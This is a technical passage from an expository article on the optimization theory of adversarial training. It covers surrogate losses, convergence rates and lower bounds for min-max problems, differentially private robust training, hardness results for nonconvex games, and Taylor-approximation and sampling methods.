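The objection is weaker for two classes. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(M)), where M is the negative margin. Because this increases with M, the same perturbations maximize both, so the zero-sum game with cross-entropy is the same as the bilevel one.

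If the search finds the highest cross-entropy in S, a low robust loss limits the share of examples that any perturbation can break, so Robey and colleagues also go too far when they write that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Their own objective is never larger than G, so it gives a limit at least as tight, but the limit from G is still valid. For a fixed number of classes K, the loss of a correct prediction never exceeds ln K, so it cannot be "arbitrarily large" as they write.

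The experiments support the new objective more clearly for attacks than for training. As an attack, BETA matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers without AutoAttack's combination of heuristics. In training, it prevented robust overfitting, in which accuracy on new images under attack falls late in training. But PGD training reached a slightly higher peak accuracy under attack than BETA before it declined, so stopping it at the right moment does about as well. Robey and colleagues conclude that an improper surrogate causes robust overfitting. BETA also trains on perturbations with a lower cross-entropy, however, which might slow overfitting by itself, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

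Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the 0-1 loss under attack, which limits what the convex version of the theorem implies about classification errors. Their own theorem applies directly to the 0-1 loss, for which the game is zero-sum, but that loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly.

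## Running time when the loss is concave in the perturbation

Fully retraining the model against each new attack can cycle forever, even when the loss is convex in the weights and linear in the perturbation. Methods that take smaller steps avoid this, and when the loss is concave in v, theorems bound the number of gradient evaluations they need. Each evaluation computes the gradient of H with respect to both w and v at a single point, which takes n forward and backward passes for n examples.

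### Gradient descent-ascent

Gradient descent-ascent moves the weights and the perturbation at the same time:

1. Calculate the gradients of H with respect to w and v at the current pair.
2. Move w against its gradient, which lowers the loss.
3. Move v along its gradient, which raises the loss, and project the result onto S.
4. Repeat.

On the linear loss with m = 0.5, r = 1 and μ = 1, complete retraining alternated between weights of −0.5 and 1.5. On the same loss, gradient descent-ascent with a step size of 0.5, started at w = 0.5 and v = 0, spirals into the saddle point at w = 0. Its distance from the saddle point halves about every five steps.

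The pair spirals inwards only because of the weight penalty, and without it would spiral outwards. With step size η, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − ημ + η² on average, so the distance shrinks only if η is smaller than μ. For μ = 0.1 the best choice is η = 0.05, and the pair then takes about 1,840 steps to get ten times closer. Halving μ would quadruple the number of steps.

If the loss is not convex in w, the usual advice is to take larger steps in v than in w, so that v stays close to the worst perturbation as the weights change. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove that if the loss is strongly concave in v, the worst perturbation moves at most κ_v times as far as the weights do over short distances. The condition number κ_v = β_v/μ_v is the smoothness constant in v divided by the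 strong concavity constant. Their algorithm works with noisy gradients, averaging recent gradients for the weights and moving w a fixed distance regardless of the gradient's length. In a run of T steps, the step size is proportional to T^(−1/2) for v and T^(−3/4) for w, ignoring logarithms, so the steps in v become larger relative to those in w as T increases.

### An accelerated proximal method

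*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* (2020) describes a faster method for exact gradients, Minimax-APPA, which breaks the problem into a series of easier ones:

1. Choose reference weights ŵ.
2. Find an approximate saddle point of H(w, v) plus a multiple of ‖w − ŵ‖₂².
3. Move ŵ slightly beyond the weights just found, in the direction of the latest move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Fix the final weights and run accelerated gradient ascent on v.

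The extra term in step 2 gives the problem strong curvature in w, so its difficulty depends mainly on v, and solving it takes about √κ_v gradient evaluations. The overshoot in step 3 provides the acceleration, which reduces the number of rounds to about √κ even if G has kinks. Here κ = β/μ is the condition number in w. The total is √(κκ_v) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

A loss that is concave but not strongly concave has μ_v = 0, which makes this bound infinite. Subtracting μ_v‖v‖₂²/2 from the loss fixes this and, as before, lowers G by at most μ_vρ²/8 if S is symmetric about zero. Choosing μ_v = 4α/ρ² keeps the change below α/2 and makes κ_v equal to β_vρ²/(4α), so the method needs about

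√(κκ_v) = (ρ/2)·√(κβ_v/α)

gradient evaluations. The diameter appears because a larger set leaves room for less added curvature. On CIFAR-10, for example, ρ is 3.48 for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and 1 for the ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.5. With the same constants, the ℓ∞ adversary makes training about 3.5 times as long.

The running-time formula can be wrong when w and v interact strongly. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* uses a single smoothness constant L for both w and v, while Lowy and Razaviyayn restate the result with separate constants β and β_v. If the loss is linear in v, β_v is 0, and the restated formula would give a running time of zero steps. It is reliable only if β and β_v are both at least L.

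*Improved Algorithms for Convex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2020) separates the constants properly for losses that are strongly convex in w and strongly concave in v. If C bounds how fast the gradient in w changes as v moves, the number of evaluations is, up to logarithms,

√(κ + κ_v + LC/(μμ_v)).

When w and v don't interact, C is 0, and with κ = κ_v = 100 the count is of order 14 instead of 100.

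### The rates side by side

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. α is the allowed error in the value of the game if the loss is convex in w, and the allowed norm of a gradient otherwise. Δ is the robust loss at the starting weights minus its lowest possible value, and σ² bounds the variance of a noisy gradient.

| Loss in w | Loss in v | Gradients | Gradient evaluations | Halving ρ multiplies them by | Halving α multiplies them by |
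|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly convex | strongly concave | exact | √(κκ_v) | 1 | about 1 |
| strongly convex | concave | exact | ρ√(κβ_v/α) | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| not convex | strongly concave | exact | LΔ√κ_v/α² | 1 | 4 |
| not convex | strongly concave | noisy | 1/α⁴, times constants | 1 | 16 |
| not convex | concave | exact | L²ρΔ/α³ | 1/2 | 8 |
| not convex | concave | noisy | L³ρ²Δσ²/α⁶ | 1/4 | 64 |

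If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, none of the rates depend on ρ. Otherwise, shrinking the perturbation set reduces the count most when gradients are noisy. For example, with L = Δ = σ = 1 and α = 0.1, reducing ρ from 2 to 1 lowers the count from on the order of 2,000 to 1,000 with exact gradients, and from 4 million to 1 million with noisy ones.

### Why the last two rows can't be improved

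*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, September 2026) proves that a broad class of gradient methods can't beat the last two rates. Known algorithms already achieve both rates, though with exact gradients only up to a logarithmic factor.

L is again the joint smoothness constant, so the gradient of H in w and v together changes by at most L times the distance moved. The meaning of α is less obvious, because G can have kinks, and near a kink the gradient may stay long all the way to the minimum. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the gradient of a smoothed version of G, the Moreau envelope, whose value at w is

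min over z of G(z) + L‖z − w‖₂².

If z* is the minimizing z, the envelope's gradient is 2L(w − z*). For G(w) = |w| and L = 1, the gradient of G has length 1 at every nonzero w, however close to the minimum. The envelope's gradient is 2w for w between −½ and ½, so it shrinks to zero as w approaches the minimum.

The hard instance is a chain of variables that all start at zero. At any point, the gradient is nonzero in at most one variable beyond the last one that has moved. A method that changes a variable only after computing a nonzero gradient for it can therefore reach only one new variable at a time. Gradient descent-ascent is such a method, with or without momentum.

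The chain contains T main weights. To get from each to the next, a method has to pass through two auxiliary weights and N perturbation values. Until the last main weight moves, the envelope's gradient is longer than α. Two limits determine how long the chain can be:

- Each main weight accounts for a drop in G of order α²/L. The total drop is at most Δ, so T can be of order LΔ/α².
- The worst perturbation gets longer in proportion to N, and it has to fit inside S, so N can be of order Lρ/α.

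Multiplying T by N gives L²ρΔ/α³.

For noisy gradients, Wu and colleagues hide most of the perturbation links. When the next link is hidden, its gradient is usually returned as zero and occasionally scaled up, so that the average is correct. Gradients at these links are smaller in a longer chain, so the same amount of noise can hide each link more often. When the noise is large, getting past a hidden link takes on the order of Nσ²/α² attempts. This second factor of N is why the rate contains ρ².

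Bounds for strongly concave losses already existed, but letting μ_v shrink to 0 in them doesn't give this result, because the worst perturbations in the constructions behind those bounds would leave any set of fixed diameter.

There is also a limit to how much a smaller ρ can reduce the count. The bounds assume that α is below a constant times Lρ. Once ρ is of order α/L, the chain has only a few perturbation values per stage, and shrinking S further can't bring the count much below LΔ/α², the known worst case for minimizing a smooth nonconvex function with no adversary.

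These lower bounds are worst cases over problems of any size. With exact gradients, the hard instance has about as many variables as the evaluations it requires, so a lower bound of a million evaluations needs about a million variables. A real network with a given loss may need far fewer evaluations. The proof also excludes methods that move variables before seeing a gradient for them, for example by random exploration. Wu and colleagues expect that the proof may extend to these methods, as such proofs often do for ordinary minimization, but they haven't shown this.

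The running-time bounds also count gradients in the weights w and the perturbation v together. The instance suggests that α⁻² gradients in w might be enough if the method uses α⁻³ gradients in v. That would resemble adversarial training with many PGD steps per weight update, but the best known algorithms need the same order of gradients in w as in v.

### Training privately against an adversary

Lowy and Razaviyayn apply the convex-concave rates to training a model that must resist perturbations without revealing its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the published model. A randomized training method is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε.

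Their theorem assumes that:

- S is convex and compact, with Euclidean diameter ρ.
- H is μ-strongly convex and β-smooth in w for every data set and every list of perturbations.
- The gradient in w is never longer than B on a ball of radius R that contains the best weights. (They write L for B.)
- H is concave and β_v-smooth in v.

The method is output perturbation, which trains the model normally and adds noise once at the end:

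1. Run a min-max solver such as Minimax-APPA until it finds an α-saddle point (ŵ, v̂).
2. Calculate the noise scale s = 2B/(μn) + 2√(2α/μ).
3. Draw a random vector z with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖₂/s).
4. Project ŵ + z onto the ball of radius R and publish the result. Discard v̂.

The first part of s bounds how far the best weights can move when one example changes. Changing an example alters G by a function whose slope is at most 2B/n, so by strong convexity the best weights move by at most 2B/(μn). The second part covers the solver's error, because ŵ can be up to √(2α/μ) from the best weights for each of the two data sets. Moving ŵ by at most s changes the density of the published weights by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires, and projection preserves this guarantee.

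Private training therefore needs a very accurate solver. The second part of s is no larger than the first only if α is at most B²/(2μn²), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times B²/μ for n = 50,000. The privacy guarantee also fails if the solver is less accurate than it reports. For a concave loss, a program can check the accuracy by reliably bounding both G(ŵ) and the minimum of H(w, v̂).

The formula for s applies when the loss is an average over the examples. For other losses, such as the largest of the n losses, the first part is 2B/μ, so more data doesn't reduce the noise.

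### How much robustness the noise costs

The excess adversarial risk is the expected robust loss of the published weights minus the lowest possible robust loss. For a model with p weights and an exact saddle point, Lowy and Razaviyayn bound it by

4κ·(B²/μ)·(p/(εn))².

Here d is both the number of weights and the number of inputs, which are equal in a linear model. An approximate solver increases the 4 to 26. Stronger privacy means a smaller ε, which weakens the bound, while doubling the data makes the bound four times as strong.

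The proof relies on a smooth function being flat at its minimum, so adding noise z there raises G by at most β‖z‖₂²/2. This step requires G itself to be β-smooth. Lowy and Razaviyayn assume only that H is smooth in w for each fixed v. That assumption doesn't guarantee that G is smooth, because a maximum of smooth losses can have a kink, so they are wrong to present it as the stronger condition.

The formula's bound can fail even with a single weight. Let the loss be −yw(x + v) + w²/2, with inputs between −1 and 1, r = ½ and R = ½. Then B = 2, μ = β = 1, and the loss is linear in v, so all the assumptions hold. If every input in the data is 0, the robust loss is G(w) = |w|/2 + w²/2, which has a kink at the best weight, w = 0. For ε = 1, the noise raises G by about 2/n + 16/n² on average, but the formula gives a bound of 16/n². With 1,000 examples, the average excess is about 126 times the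 bound.

Without smoothness, noise z can still raise G by at most B‖z‖₂, and since the average length of z is ps/ε, an exact saddle point gives the bound

2·(B²/μ)·p/(εn).

This always holds under their assumptions, but it improves only in proportion to n. If the loss were strongly concave in v, G would be smooth with constant β + C²/μ_v, which would restore the faster rate.

By strong convexity, the robust loss at every point of the ball is within B²/(2μ) of its minimum. The valid bound therefore improves on this only if n is larger than 4p/ε. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10-sized images, with p = 3,072 and ε = 1, this requires more than 12,288 examples. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about a quarter of B²/(2μ).

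When p is large, it helps to use a weaker form of privacy, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows an additional difference of δ in the probabilities. For this form, Lowy and Razaviyayn use Gaussian noise, which replaces p in the bounds with √p times a factor that grows slowly as δ shrinks.

### The diameter and the extra √n

Lowy and Razaviyayn note that ρ does not appear in any of these risk bounds, though it affects the running time and the constants B, β, β_v and μ may depend on it.

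For an average of n losses and p at least ε, their count of gradient evaluations is of order

n^(3/2)·ρ·√(ββ_v)/B,

ignoring logarithms. A factor of n comes from the accuracy that privacy demands, since α shrinks like 1/n² and the count grows like 1/√α. The remaining √n comes from the joint adversary, whose set Sⁿ has diameter ρ√n. Each evaluation processes all n examples, so the total work grows like n^(5/2).

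For an average loss, the extra √n is unnecessary if β_v is the constant for a single example. Averaging divides each example's contribution to the loss by n, which makes H flatter in the joint perturbation and cancels the effect of the larger diameter. If we rescale the joint perturbation to u = v/√n, the set of all u has diameter ρ, and the smoothness constants of the average in w and u, including the one for their interaction, are no larger than those of one example. Minimax-APPA then needs on the order of nρ√(ββ_v)/B evaluations, and the total work grows like n². For 50,000 images, the √n removed is about 224.

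The same change of units works for the nonconvex rate with exact gradients. It doesn't automatically work for noisy gradients, because sampling one image at a time gives a much noisier estimate of the gradient for the whole list of perturbations. For losses that aren't averages, the √n may not be just an artifact of the units.

### Constants that grow with the radius

The regression with one weight shows how the radius can affect a bound that doesn't mention it. The loss is (1 − w(1 + v))², and its second derivative in w is 2(1 + v)². As v ranges over [−r, r], this curvature ranges from μ = 2(1 − r)² to β = 2(1 + r)², so

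κ = ((1 + r)/(1 − r))².

The table also assumes weights between −1 and 1, which gives B = 2(1 + r)(2 + r).

| r | ρ | μ | κ | ρ√κ | B²/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 112.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 361 | 34.2 | 6,072 |

When r increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the diameter becomes 1.8 times as large, the factor ρ√κ in the running time 11.4 times as large, and the factor B²/μ in the risk bound, which does not contain ρ, 54 times as large. At r = 1 the adversary can erase the input, so the loss has no curvature in w for v = −1, and both factors are infinite.

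These numbers only illustrate the constants, because this loss is not concave in v. But a small change produces a game that satisfies the assumptions and has the same κ. Let the adversary flip a biased coin again, choosing r with probability q and −r otherwise:

H(w, q) = q(1 − (1 + r)w)² + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − r)w)².

The robust loss is unchanged, and H is now linear in q. The curvature of H in w still ranges from 2(1 − r)² to 2(1 + r)², but the adversary's set of probabilities has diameter √2 for every r, so the radius r affects only the constants.

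A weight penalty limits this growth. Adding w²/2 to the loss reduces κ at r = 0.9 from 361 to about 8. It also shrinks the best weight from 1 to about 0.2, so training is faster but produces a different model.

### How often the loss is concave

Lowy and Razaviyayn describe concavity in v as a standard assumption in work on min-max problems. This assumption is very restrictive for adversarial training, even for linear models.

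Suppose the prediction is w·(x + v) with nonzero w, and the loss is convex in the prediction. Then the loss is convex in v as well. A function that is both convex and concave is linear apart from a constant, so the assumption holds only if the loss is a straight line over the whole range of predictions the adversary can produce. Common losses do as follows:

| Loss of a linear model | Concave in v? |
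|---|---|
| −y·w·(x + v) | always |
| hinge | only if no perturbation in S takes the margin across 1 |
| logistic | never, unless w = 0 |
| squared error | never, unless w = 0 |

The theorem also requires concavity for every w in the ball and every possible data set, which normally rules out the hinge loss too. None of these losses is strongly concave in v, so the rates without ρ do not apply either.

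The same result holds for ReLU networks with cross-entropy. Within each region of the input space where the network is linear, the loss is convex in v and curves upwards in any direction in which the class probabilities change. The loss can therefore be concave over S only if those probabilities are constant within every region that S meets. Small changes to the input would then have almost no effect on the network's predictions.

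Subtracting a penalty for large perturbations can make the loss concave. In the regression with r = 0.5, subtracting v² is enough for all weights between −1 and 1. But at the best weight, w = 1, the penalty cancels the v² loss that the adversary causes, and the robust loss drops from 0.25 to 0. The new objective therefore no longer measures the harm that the original adversary can do to this model.

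Letting the adversary choose probabilities, as in the game with q, makes the loss concave in the adversary's choice without changing the robust loss. The loss must still be convex in w. For linear models with a convex loss, the adversary only needs to choose among the extreme points of S. This is feasible for an ℓ₁ ball but not for an ℓ∞ ball, which has far too many extreme points.

Private training of linear models doesn't need either remedy. The proof that output perturbation protects privacy requires only that G be strongly convex with bounded slope and that the solver get within α of the lowest robust loss. Lowy and Razaviyayn note that concavity isn't strictly necessary, though they still require a saddle point. For a linear model, a program can use the exact formula for the worst perturbation and minimize G directly. Logistic and hinge losses both qualify if a weight penalty supplies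 the strong convexity. The running time then no longer includes the min-max solver or its dependence on ρ, although the radius still appears in G and its constants.

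## Running time when the loss is not concave in the perturbation

The loss of a neural network is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, so the running times above do not apply to it, and a saddle point may not exist. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give the example of the loss (w − v)², with w and v between 0 and 1, which has no saddle point. If the model moves first, its best choice is w = ½, and the adversary then makes the loss ¼. If the adversary moves first, the model sets w = v and the loss is 0. They also prove that deciding whether a game has an approximate saddle point is NP-hard, even when the allowed error is a fixed constant.

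### Local equilibria

A more modest goal is a local equilibrium, a pair (w, v) from which neither side can gain more than α by moving a distance of at most τ. Let K be the steepest slope of the loss and L its joint smoothness constant. The difficulty then depends on τ:

| Distance τ | Does a local equilibrium exist? | How hard is it to find one? |
|---|---|---|
| below α/K | yes, every pair is one | trivial |
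| below √(2α/L) | yes, always | PPAD-complete, with hardness proved from √(α/L) upwards |
| as large as the sets the two sides choose from | not always | NP-hard |

With K = L = 1 and α = 0.01, the first two limits are 0.01 and 0.14. The problem gets easier as the search region shrinks, and it becomes trivial once the loss can't change by α within it. The diameter of S can be much larger than τ. But if ρ itself is below α/K, the adversary can never gain α by moving, so only the weights remain to be found.

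PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a collection of one-way paths, described by a short program that returns the neighbours of any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. An end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem. Such a method would make every problem in the class solvable in polynomial time, including the search for Nash equilibria in ordinary games.

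Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without assuming any unproved conjecture, that a method using only the loss's values and gradients needs a number of evaluations exponential in at least one of 1/α, L, K and the number of variables. For minimization, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a loss between −1 and 1 in about L/α evaluations.

Min-max optimization differs from minimization because the loss can cycle. In minimization, every improvement lowers the loss, so a path of improvements must end once it uses up the available range. In a game, the adversary might raise the loss from 0 to 1 and the model might lower it to 0 again. After a thousand such moves the loss is still 0 or 1, so we can't tell from its value how far along the path the two sides are.

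This theorem does not cover adversarial training, and that gap remained open for several years. The proof uses a constraint that ties w and v together, so the adversary's options depend on the weights, whereas in adversarial training S is the same for all weights. Such a constraint can make the problem hard by itself. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that when the two sides have different constraints of this kind, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear loss, which is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. With separate convex, compact sets, a bilinear loss is one of the easiest cases.

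*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the open case, in which each side chooses freely from its own cube. Finding a pair at which the Frank-Wolfe gap is at most α for both sides is PPAD-hard, even if 1/α, L and K grow only polynomially with the number of variables. The most common perturbation set, an ℓ∞ ball, is a cube, so the result covers its shape.

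The proof builds a loss that encodes a logic circuit. A node has the value 1 if its part of w differs a lot from its part of v, and 0 if the two nearly agree. The earlier proofs needed the extra constraint to keep w and v close together. In the new loss, a gate can give a wrong output only where w and v nearly agree, and any such point gives a solution to a second hard problem encoded in the loss. Any local equilibrium therefore gives a solution to one hard problem or the other. The theorem rules out a method that is fast for every smooth loss, but it doesn't show that typical networks are hard, because the loss of a trained image classifier may look nothing like this construction.

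### When an equilibrium is the wrong target

A local equilibrium may also be a poor model. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, illustrate this with the problem

min over w of max over v in [−2, 2] of wv − v³/3.

For w between 0 and 4, the worst perturbation is either v = −2, with a loss of 8/3 − 2w, or v = √w, with a loss of ⅔·w^(3/2). The first loss falls as w grows and the second rises, so the robust loss G reaches its minimum of ⅔ at w = 1, where the two are equal.

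At an equilibrium, the gradient in w must be zero, and that gradient is v, so v = 0. The gradient in v is w − v², so w must also be 0. Both gradients are zero only at (0, 0), but G(0) is 8/3, four times the minimum of G. The point v = 0 isn't even a local maximum of the loss at w = 0, because −v³/3 increases as v becomes negative.

Ostrovskii and colleagues call (1, −2) the unique solution, but at w = 1 the perturbation v = 1 gives the same loss as v = −2, so only the weight is unique. As in the regression with one weight, the adversary can randomize between the two tied perturbations. If it plays −2 with probability ⅓ and 1 with probability ⅔, the average of v is zero and the expected loss is ⅔ for every weight.

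A real attacker moves last, so G is the quantity to minimize. Ostrovskii and colleagues aim for a stationary point of G instead of an equilibrium.

### Small sets and Taylor polynomials

If S contained only one perturbation, adversarial training would be ordinary training, and gradient descent would find a stationary point. Ostrovskii and colleagues extend this to sets that are convex, compact and small:

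1. Fix a point v̂ in S, for example v̂ = 0.
2. Replace the loss by its Taylor polynomial of order k in v around v̂.
3. Find weights that are stationary to within α/6 for the min-max problem with the polynomial.
4. Keep these weights, which are stationary to within α for the original problem if S is small enough.

For k = 0 and v̂ = 0, the polynomial is the loss on the unperturbed examples, so the third step is ordinary training. The polynomial is linear in v for k = 1 and quadratic for k = 2. The measure of stationarity is the gradient of the Moreau envelope of G, as in the lower bounds for concave losses, but with β in place of L.

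Let M_k bound how fast the k-th derivative in v changes. M₀ is then the steepest slope in v, and M₁ is β_v. As before, C bounds how fast the gradient in w changes as v moves. Up to a constant factor, the diameter ρ may be as large as the larger of

(k + 1)·(α²/(βM_k))^(1/(k + 1)) and α/C.

When α is small, this limit is of order α for k = 0 and k = 1, and of order α^(2/3) for k = 2.

The first expression comes from the Taylor error, which is at most e = M_kρ^(k + 1)/(k + 1)! everywhere on S. The robust loss of the polynomial, Ĝ, therefore differs from G by at most e. The envelope's gradient at w is 2β(w − z*), where z* minimizes G(z) + β‖z − w‖₂². This function of z is β-strongly convex, and so is the same function with Ĝ in place of G, apart from a small correction to β. Two such functions that differ by at most e have minimizers at most √(2e/β) apart. The two envelope gradients therefore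 differ by at most

2β·√(2e/β) = √(8βe).

Keeping this below a fixed fraction of α requires ρ^(k + 1) to be at most of order α²/(βM_k).

The second expression follows more simply from the fact that the gradients in w at any two perturbations in S differ by at most Cρ. If Cρ is well below α, the weight updates depend little on which perturbation is worst.

For an average over n examples, ρ can again be the diameter of a single example's set, without the extra √n.

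The table shows the largest diameter the theorem allows if all the theorem's constants equal 1 and the correction to β is zero. The last column gives the order of the number of steps needed to solve the polynomial problem.

| k | Largest ρ for α = 0.1 | Largest ρ for α = 0.01 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0042 | 0.00042 | α⁻² |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.0042 | α⁻² |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.037 | α^(−13/3) |

### Why the limits can't be much larger

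A loss with one weight shows why k = 0 can't allow more than order α. Let

H(w, v) = (w − 1)²/2 + wv, with S = [−ρ/2, ρ/2].

Ordinary training returns w = 1. At this point, G(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + ρ|w|/2 has slope ρ/2, and its envelope has slope ρ/3 for small ρ. Ordinary training therefore reaches accuracy α only if ρ is at most 3α. A linear approximation would solve this example exactly, since the loss is linear in v.

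Ostrovskii and colleagues construct such failures for every k. In each, the envelope of the original problem has a large gradient at an exact stationary point of the polynomial problem. For small α, their examples match the upper limits up to a constant that depends on k. A better proof could therefore improve the constants but not the powers of α, unless it assumed more about the loss.

The powers improve with k, but this doesn't help in practice because maximizing a polynomial of degree 3 is already NP-hard. For a sufficiently smooth loss, letting k grow like 2·log(1/α) would keep the allowed diameter constant as α shrinks.

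### What each order costs

For k = 0, projected gradient descent on the weights is enough. For k = 1, Ostrovskii and colleagues alternate between one update of v and one of w. Both methods take on the order of α⁻² steps. The earlier bound for losses that are concave in v falls to the same order once ρ is of order α/L.

When the weights and the perturbation interact weakly, with C² at most about ββ_v, the method for k = 1 is single-step adversarial training with the whole training set in every weight update. If v̂ = 0 and the perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball, the single step is the fast gradient sign method. When the interaction is stronger, the method takes a shorter step in v and also needs products with mixed second derivatives.

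The guarantee for the k = 1 algorithm has much worse constants than the general theorem. If all the constants are 1, it requires ρ to be at most α/200, about 1/80 of what the table allows for k = 1.

For k = 2, each weight update requires maximizing a quadratic that may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If S is a Euclidean ball, an iterative method can find this maximum using only products of the second-derivative matrix with vectors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm takes on the order of α⁻⁴ weight updates with about α^(−1/3) products each, for a total of α^(−13/3). Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the work by about 21,500, compared with 100 for the simpler methods.

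This algorithm requires the perturbation set to be a Euclidean ball. Maximizing a quadratic over a cube is NP-hard because Max-Cut is a special case, and Ostrovskii and colleagues cite similar results for the ℓ₁ ball. The version that allows the largest diameters therefore doesn't cover the ℓ∞ balls that most image experiments use.

### Are image perturbations small enough?

Ostrovskii and colleagues present adversarial training as a natural application, because an attack on an image must be small to stay imperceptible. However, a set of imperceptible perturbations may still be too large for the theorem. With all constants equal to 1 and α = 0.1, the limit on the set's diameter for k = 2 is 0.17. The usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has a diameter of 3.48, about twenty times the limit, and the ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.5 has a diameter of 1, about six times the limit.

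The constants of a real network may be far from 1, so these ratios are only illustrations. The conditions depend on how much the loss and its gradients change across S, so changing the units doesn't affect them. For example, measuring pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies the diameter ρ by 255, but it also divides C by 255 and M_k by 255^(k + 1).

In the runs of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, single-step training started from v = 0 worked up to a radius of 6/255 and collapsed beyond that. This broadly agrees with the theorem, since the k = 1 method works on small sets and can fail on larger ones. But the theorem assumes that one value of β_v holds for all weights, whereas in the collapsed networks the loss had become much less linear during training.

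The theorem covers smooth losses on convex, compact sets whose diameter shrinks with α. It guarantees weights at which the envelope of G is nearly flat, though G may still be high there. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, which have no finite β_v. For a fixed radius such as 8/255, its condition fails once α is small enough, unless the loss is a polynomial of degree k or less in v or hardly interacts with the weights.

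### Sampling the set

Non-concavity makes the inner maximization hard, but the outer problem remains manageable. Ostrovskii and colleagues cite a result that if a program can return the worst perturbation for any weights, on the order of α⁻⁴ calls to it are enough. The result holds for S of any size. For image classifiers, though, complete verifiers are far too slow to serve as that program.

Another way to approximate the worst perturbation is to draw N points from S and take the one with the largest loss. Its loss is below the maximum by at most b times the steepest slope of the loss, where the coverage radius b is the greatest distance from any point of S to the nearest sample.

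Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, reduce this error to order b². To the loss at each sample, they add the improvement that one projected gradient step is guaranteed to make:

q(w, v) = H(w, v) + max over z in S of [g·(z − v) − (L′/2)‖z − v‖₂²].

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, and L′ is slightly larger than the smoothness constant L. The value q(w, v) never exceeds G(w), because the loss at z is at least as high as the estimate. Let v* be a worst perturbation and v the sample nearest to it. Setting z = v* in the formula shows that q(w, v) is at most (L + L′)b²/2 below G(w).

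The largest of these N numbers has kinks as a function of the weights, so Luo and colleagues replace it with the smooth function s·log(Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/s)). This function exceeds the maximum by at most s·log N, but its curvature can grow like 1/s. Their algorithm therefore starts with few samples and a large s, then adds samples and lowers s as the weights improve.

The method assumes that S is convex and compact. S can have any diameter, but its dimension limits the method. For the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the single sample v = 0 gives a coverage radius of 1.74. Halving this radius with a regular grid takes 2^3,072 samples.

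Luo and colleagues tested the method with at most five perturbation variables. In an artificial problem with two variables, the error shrank roughly like b^2.01, compared with b^1.24 for plain sampling. They also trained logistic regression models on tumour data and voice recordings, letting the adversary rescale five groups of features by up to 35%. Compared with plain sampling, the method lowered the robust loss on test data by 0.4% to 17.2% for the tumour data and by 16.3% to 31.3% for the recordings.

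However, these two regression problems don't need sampling. The prediction is linear in the five scaling factors, so the loss is convex in the perturbation and the worst case is at one of the 32 corners of the box. Checking all the corners gives the exact robust loss, which the experiments approximated with up to 1,024 random samples. The experiments show an advantage over plain sampling but give little evidence about harder losses, which have no such shortcut.

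Yi, Pan and colleagues (2026) study smoothing for ordinary minimization in *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing*. Smoothing widens the region around the global minimum in which the function is convex, but it also introduces error into the solution. They prove that a method that gradually reduces the smoothing can reach the global minimum. Their problem has no adversary and hence no set S, so the result at most suggests a way to improve the inner search.

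### Very wide networks

Earlier convergence proofs assumed a very wide network instead of concavity. With enough neurons in each layer, gradient descent can fit the training data while the weights barely move from their random starting values. Over such short distances, the network's output is almost linear in the weights w, so cross-entropy is almost convex in w for every perturbation.

This is enough for a guarantee even if the search for perturbations is poor. Suppose the loss is exactly convex in w. At step t, let the search return any v_t in S, and let g_t be the gradient in w at that perturbation. For any fixed weights w°,

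H(w_t, v_t) ≤ H(w°, v_t) + g_t·(w_t − w°) ≤ G(w°) + g_t·(w_t − w°).

With a suitable step size, gradient descent makes the average of the last term small, so the average loss on the perturbations found during training is at most slightly above G(w°). S must be bounded so that the near-linearity holds for every perturbed input, but it doesn't have to be convex. The bound doesn't cover perturbations that the search missed, so the guarantee is weak if the search is weak.

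Ruiqi Gao, Tianle Cai and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this type in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They needed a width exponential in the number of inputs to show that weights with a low robust loss exist near the starting point. Yi Zhang, Orestis Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the width and the running time to polynomial for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires the perturbation balls around different training examples to be separated, so the spacing of the data limits the radius of S.

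Later work cast doubt on how much robustness is possible when the weights stay so close to their starting values. Yunjuan Wang, Enayat Ullah and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that wide networks in this regime can generalize well and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step.

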